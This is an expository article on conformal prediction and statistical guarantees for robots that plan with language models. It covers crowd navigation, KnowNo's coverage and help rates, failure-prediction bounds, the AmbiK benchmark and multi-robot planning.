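People near a robot adjust their movements to it, so a new route can change the behaviour the robot has to predict. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recalibrating while the robot plans. The software first plans a route as if its predictions of the pedestrians were exact. It then simulates pedestrians reacting to that route, measures the prediction errors, uses conformal prediction to set safety distances and plans again. It repeats this until the plan settles or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

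The safety theorem assumes that the plan has settled and that a route satisfying the safety distances exists. It also uses a union bound, which adds the error levels across pedestrians and future time steps. With a 5% error level and five time steps, the prediction for one pedestrian is covered at every step with at least 75% probability. For ten pedestrians, the error levels add up to 250%, so the theorem gives no guarantee that the robot will avoid all of them. A 90% guarantee would require an error level of 0.2% for each pedestrian at each time step.

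Huang and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated trips through crowds of ten pedestrians. Its safety distances achieved 93% coverage, compared with 85% for a baseline calibrated on pedestrians with no robot present. As in the maze, better coverage didn't lead to fewer collisions. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of trips, compared with 99% for the baseline.

One round of recalibration worked about as well as ten in these tests. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians following the same rules as those in the calibration simulator. They expect real crowds to require more rounds and leave that experiment to future work. More rounds would help the plan converge, but they wouldn't correct a simulator in which people step aside when real people would stop.

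## Does the promised success rate hold for every kind of task, and how much human help does it take?

Even when a robot's tasks match its calibration set, the promised success rate is an average over all of them. Suppose nine tenths of a robot's tasks are easy and the rest are hard, and it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, so it meets an 85% target. If hard tasks later make up half of the total, the rate falls to 65%, even though the robot is no worse at either kind.

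KnowNo guarantees only the overall success rate across the tasks it was calibrated for, which statisticians call marginal coverage. The success rate for one kind of task, or for one particular input, is called conditional coverage and is not guaranteed.

In KnowNo's kitchen trials, Ren and colleagues drew the instructions evenly from seven types. These included plain requests, such as "Bring me a Coke", and potentially unsafe ones, such as putting a bowl on the stove when one of the bowls might not be stove-safe. Each type made up about 14% of the tasks, so a robot that failed on every potentially unsafe instruction and got everything else right would have succeeded in 86% of cases and met the 85% target. Nothing suggests that their robot did this, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

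### Why no method can cover every input

Guaranteeing 85% coverage for each individual input would fix this, but Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can do so usefully without further assumptions about the distribution. Their theorem applies to prediction sets in general, not just to KnowNo.

The calibration set almost never contains the exact input that the robot will meet next, so it gives no direct evidence about which answer is right for that input. To guarantee 85% coverage for that input under any distribution, a method must include each possible answer, right or wrong, at least 85% of the time. With KnowNo's five options, the average prediction set would hold at least 5 × 0.85 = 4.25 of them. Strictly, the theorem requires inputs that never repeat exactly, which describes camera images better than short typed instructions.

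Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, studied the weaker requirement of 85% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A crude way to meet it is to cut the overall error rate from 15% to 1.5%, because even if every error fell in the same tenth of cases, coverage there would still be 85%. They proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

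Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance, because engineers can calibrate on each group separately. Ren and colleagues did this in a simulated tabletop experiment where instructions were vague about attributes (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), numbers ("a few blocks") or positions ("next to the green bowl"). At an hour and a half of labelling per group, three groups take about four and a half hours, and twenty would take 30.

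Rare tasks are harder to cover because each group needs enough examples of its own. Guaranteeing 85% coverage with 99% confidence takes at least 29 calibration examples per group. With 29 to 41 examples, the cut-off has to be the highest score in the group, so a single odd example can make the robot ask for help with almost everything. The robot also has to recognise which group a new request belongs to.

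### Separate limits for missed failures and false alarms

An average error rate can also conceal how often each kind of error occurs. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, a paper from Majumdar's group, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict a robot's failures from its camera images and raise an alarm beforehand. A drone could then stop, or a robot arm could call a supervisor. Such a predictor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits only the sum of the two errors.

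They use a simple example to show why the total error rate can mislead. A robot fails if two random numbers between −1 and 1 add up to at least 1, and the predictor sees only the first number. Failures happen in 12.5% of runs. Success is at least as likely as failure whatever the first number is, so the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. Its total error rate is 12.5%, but it misses every failure, and more data wouldn't help.

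Farid and colleagues therefore derived a bound on either the share of failures that are missed or the share of successful runs that trigger false alarms. Engineers can also weight the two errors, for example to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed crashes.

The predictors were tested on a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping mugs. The limits in this table are for total error.

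| Test | Robot's failure rate without alarms | Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

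On hardware, the drone's predictors caught all 11 crashes and raised three false alarms in 19 safe flights. The arm's predictors missed two of 23 failures and raised eight false alarms in 67 successful grasps. These are good results, but with only 11 crashes, the drone's true miss rate could be as high as 28%. The team chose the drone's predictors for their low total error, so the flights didn't directly test the separate limits. In simulation, those limits were close to the measured rates.

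Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when failures are very rare, as with a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time. The main penalty in the limit on missed failures is the ordinary PAC-Bayes penalty divided by the failure rate, so it is four times the ordinary penalty if the robot fails in a quarter of runs and a thousand times if it fails in one run out of a thousand. By this formula, engineers would need hundreds of millions of training environments to get a useful limit at the lower failure rate. The limit is also an average over environments, so a predictor could meet it and still miss most failures with glass mugs, for example.

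### How often KnowNo asks for help

A robot can meet any coverage target by showing a person all five options at every step. If the person always answered correctly, the robot would never follow a wrong plan. But the person would be doing all the planning, so a success rate means little without the help rate.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold. They tuned this baseline to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans. The language model was PaLM 2 except where the table names another.

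| Test | Method | Correct plans | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | No help | 41% | Never |
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting | Baseline | 76% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Baseline | 87% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | KnowNo with GPT-3.5 | 87% | 86% of trials |

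KnowNo asked less often than the baseline, and its questions greatly improved the plans. But in food sorting, it asked a question in all but 8% of trials. Much of this was due to the task, because the prompt gave the person's tastes for only ten of the 28 foods. It would have covered all three foods on the table in only about 4% of trials, so even an excellent planner would usually have had to ask or guess.

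As expected of a weaker model, GPT-3.5 needed more human help to reach the same success rate. It was biased towards the options labelled D and E over A and B.

The amount of human help also varied widely with the type of task. In the tabletop simulation, with the same 85% target, KnowNo asked for help with 18% of the instructions that were vague about attributes, 69% of those vague about positions and 79% of those vague about numbers.

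KnowNo's claim to ask for "minimal help" means that it minimises the average number of options in its prediction sets, provided the model's confidences are true probabilities. This does not necessarily minimise the number of questions. The robot asks whenever a set has more than one option, so two sets of two options lead to two questions, while sets of one and five lead to only one despite their larger average. In the kitchen test, a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, yet the robot still asked in 67% of trials. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and suggest that future work could maximise the number of single-option sets instead.

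### Do the questions match the ambiguity?

A robot can also meet its target success rate by guessing at ambiguous instructions instead of asking for help. Suppose a fifth of instructions don't specify which of two equally likely drawers to use, and the language model always puts nearly all its confidence in the top one. If it handles every other instruction correctly, it is right in 90% of cases. Basic calibration at 85% can then produce only single-option sets, so the robot never asks and gets half of the ambiguous tasks wrong.

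Ren and colleagues give an example of this bias. A person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but the counter held both a Coke and a Sprite, and the kitchen had two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. That happened to be what the person wanted, so the trial counted as a success without help.

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) criticise KnowNo's two main measures, success rate and help rate, for missing such problems in *Introspective Planning*. A low help rate can be a bad sign if many instructions are ambiguous. A trial can also count as a success when the robot asks a bad question. If someone asks for a soda, the robot can offer a Coke, a Sprite or an apple and still succeed, as long as the right soda is on the list. They add an "overask rate", the share of clear tasks in which the robot is uncertain, and an "overstep rate",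 the share of confident decisions that are wrong.

Liang and colleagues also try to improve the language model's judgement before the conformal step. For each of 400 example tasks, a person marks the valid options and the model writes an explanation of why they are valid. When a new task arrives, the software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. They report fewer unnecessary questions than with KnowNo, with the same kind of statistical guarantee. That guarantee still covers only average success and doesn't limit the overask or overstep rate. The method also needs the 400 examples on top of the 400 used for calibration.

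Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) created a harder test, *AmbiK*, a set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. In each pair, one instruction is clear and the other is nearly identical but ambiguous. For example, the robot is told to fill either "the glass food storage container" or just "the food storage container" with honey, in a kitchen that has a glass one and a plastic one. The robot should ask for help when the ambiguity depends on the person's preferences, but usually not when common sense or safety rules can settle it.

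With an 80% target, KnowNo never asked for help when it used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, it asked for help on 50% of the preference tasks and 52% of the clear ones. Two other conformal methods did little better. LAP, which also considers whether an action is possible and safe, never asked for help with the GPT models. LofreeCP, which samples repeated answers instead of using the model's probabilities, asked for help on 24% of preference tasks and 34% of clear ones with GPT-3.5. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the models, especially the GPT ones, were overconfident in their first choice.

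This is good evidence that KnowNo's questions can have little to do with whether a task is ambiguous, but weak evidence against its coverage guarantee. The AmbiK version offered four options and left out KnowNo's fifth, "an option not listed here", so the right answer could be missing. It also counted an empty prediction set as a decision not to ask for help, whereas KnowNo asks unless the set contains exactly one option.

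AmbiK's coverage score is doubtful too. It counts keywords from the correct action. On clear tasks with GPT-4, a baseline that always follows the model's first suggestion scored 0%, while another that starts from a suggestion produced by the same prompt scored 69%. On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, however, the AmbiK team's version of KnowNo succeeded 79% of the time and asked for help in at least 80% of cases, much like the original. The poor results therefore probably come from both AmbiK's harder tasks and the changes to the method.

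### Reducing the number of questions

Later work from Majumdar's group lets the user limit how often the robot asks for help. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that has to infer a person's sorting rule from a few examples. A carrot might belong with the vegetables or with the orange objects. The robot predicts the person's possible intentions, plans an action for each, and asks only if the actions differ. If the rule could be "vegetables" or "produce" but the carrot goes in the same bin either way, the robot doesn't need to ask.

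The user can set separate limits on how often the robot fails and how often it asks for help. The software tries different confidence thresholds and model settings on the calibration data, and keeps those that a statistical test shows, with high confidence, stay within both limits. If both limits are very low, there may be no setting that passes. Lidard and colleagues report that their method needs 5% to 30% less human help than the baselines. The limit on questions addresses the problem of a robot that meets its success target by always asking for help, but both limits are still averages over all tasks.

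Another way to reduce questions is to break a decision into smaller ones. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended KnowNo's sequence-level calibration to teams of robots. A centralised version treats the team as one robot, so two robots with 28 possible actions each have 28 × 28 = 784 joint options. In the new method, the robots choose in turn, each from its own 28 options. With a 90% target and Llama-3-8B, the two-robot team's help rate was 8%, compared with 30% for the centralised version.

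Wang and colleagues also tested the method on 110 simulated household missions with one to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5, the plans were right 94.6% of the time for a 90% target and 96.6% for a 95% target, and the robots asked for help in 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions. These help rates are per decision, so comparing them with KnowNo's much higher rates can be misleading. If a mission has 20 decisions and questions arise independently, a 4.4% rate means at least one question in about 60% of missions. The success rates combine small and large teams, so they could hide worse results for the largest ones.

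Better models should reduce the help rate further. With the 90% target, the rate was 25% of decisions with Llama-2-7B and 8.9% with the newer Llama-3-8B. All these experiments used language models from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably need less help. But a better model can't remove the ambiguity in an instruction. If a person is equally likely to mean either of two bowls, a robot has to ask at least 70% of the time to be right in 85% of such cases.
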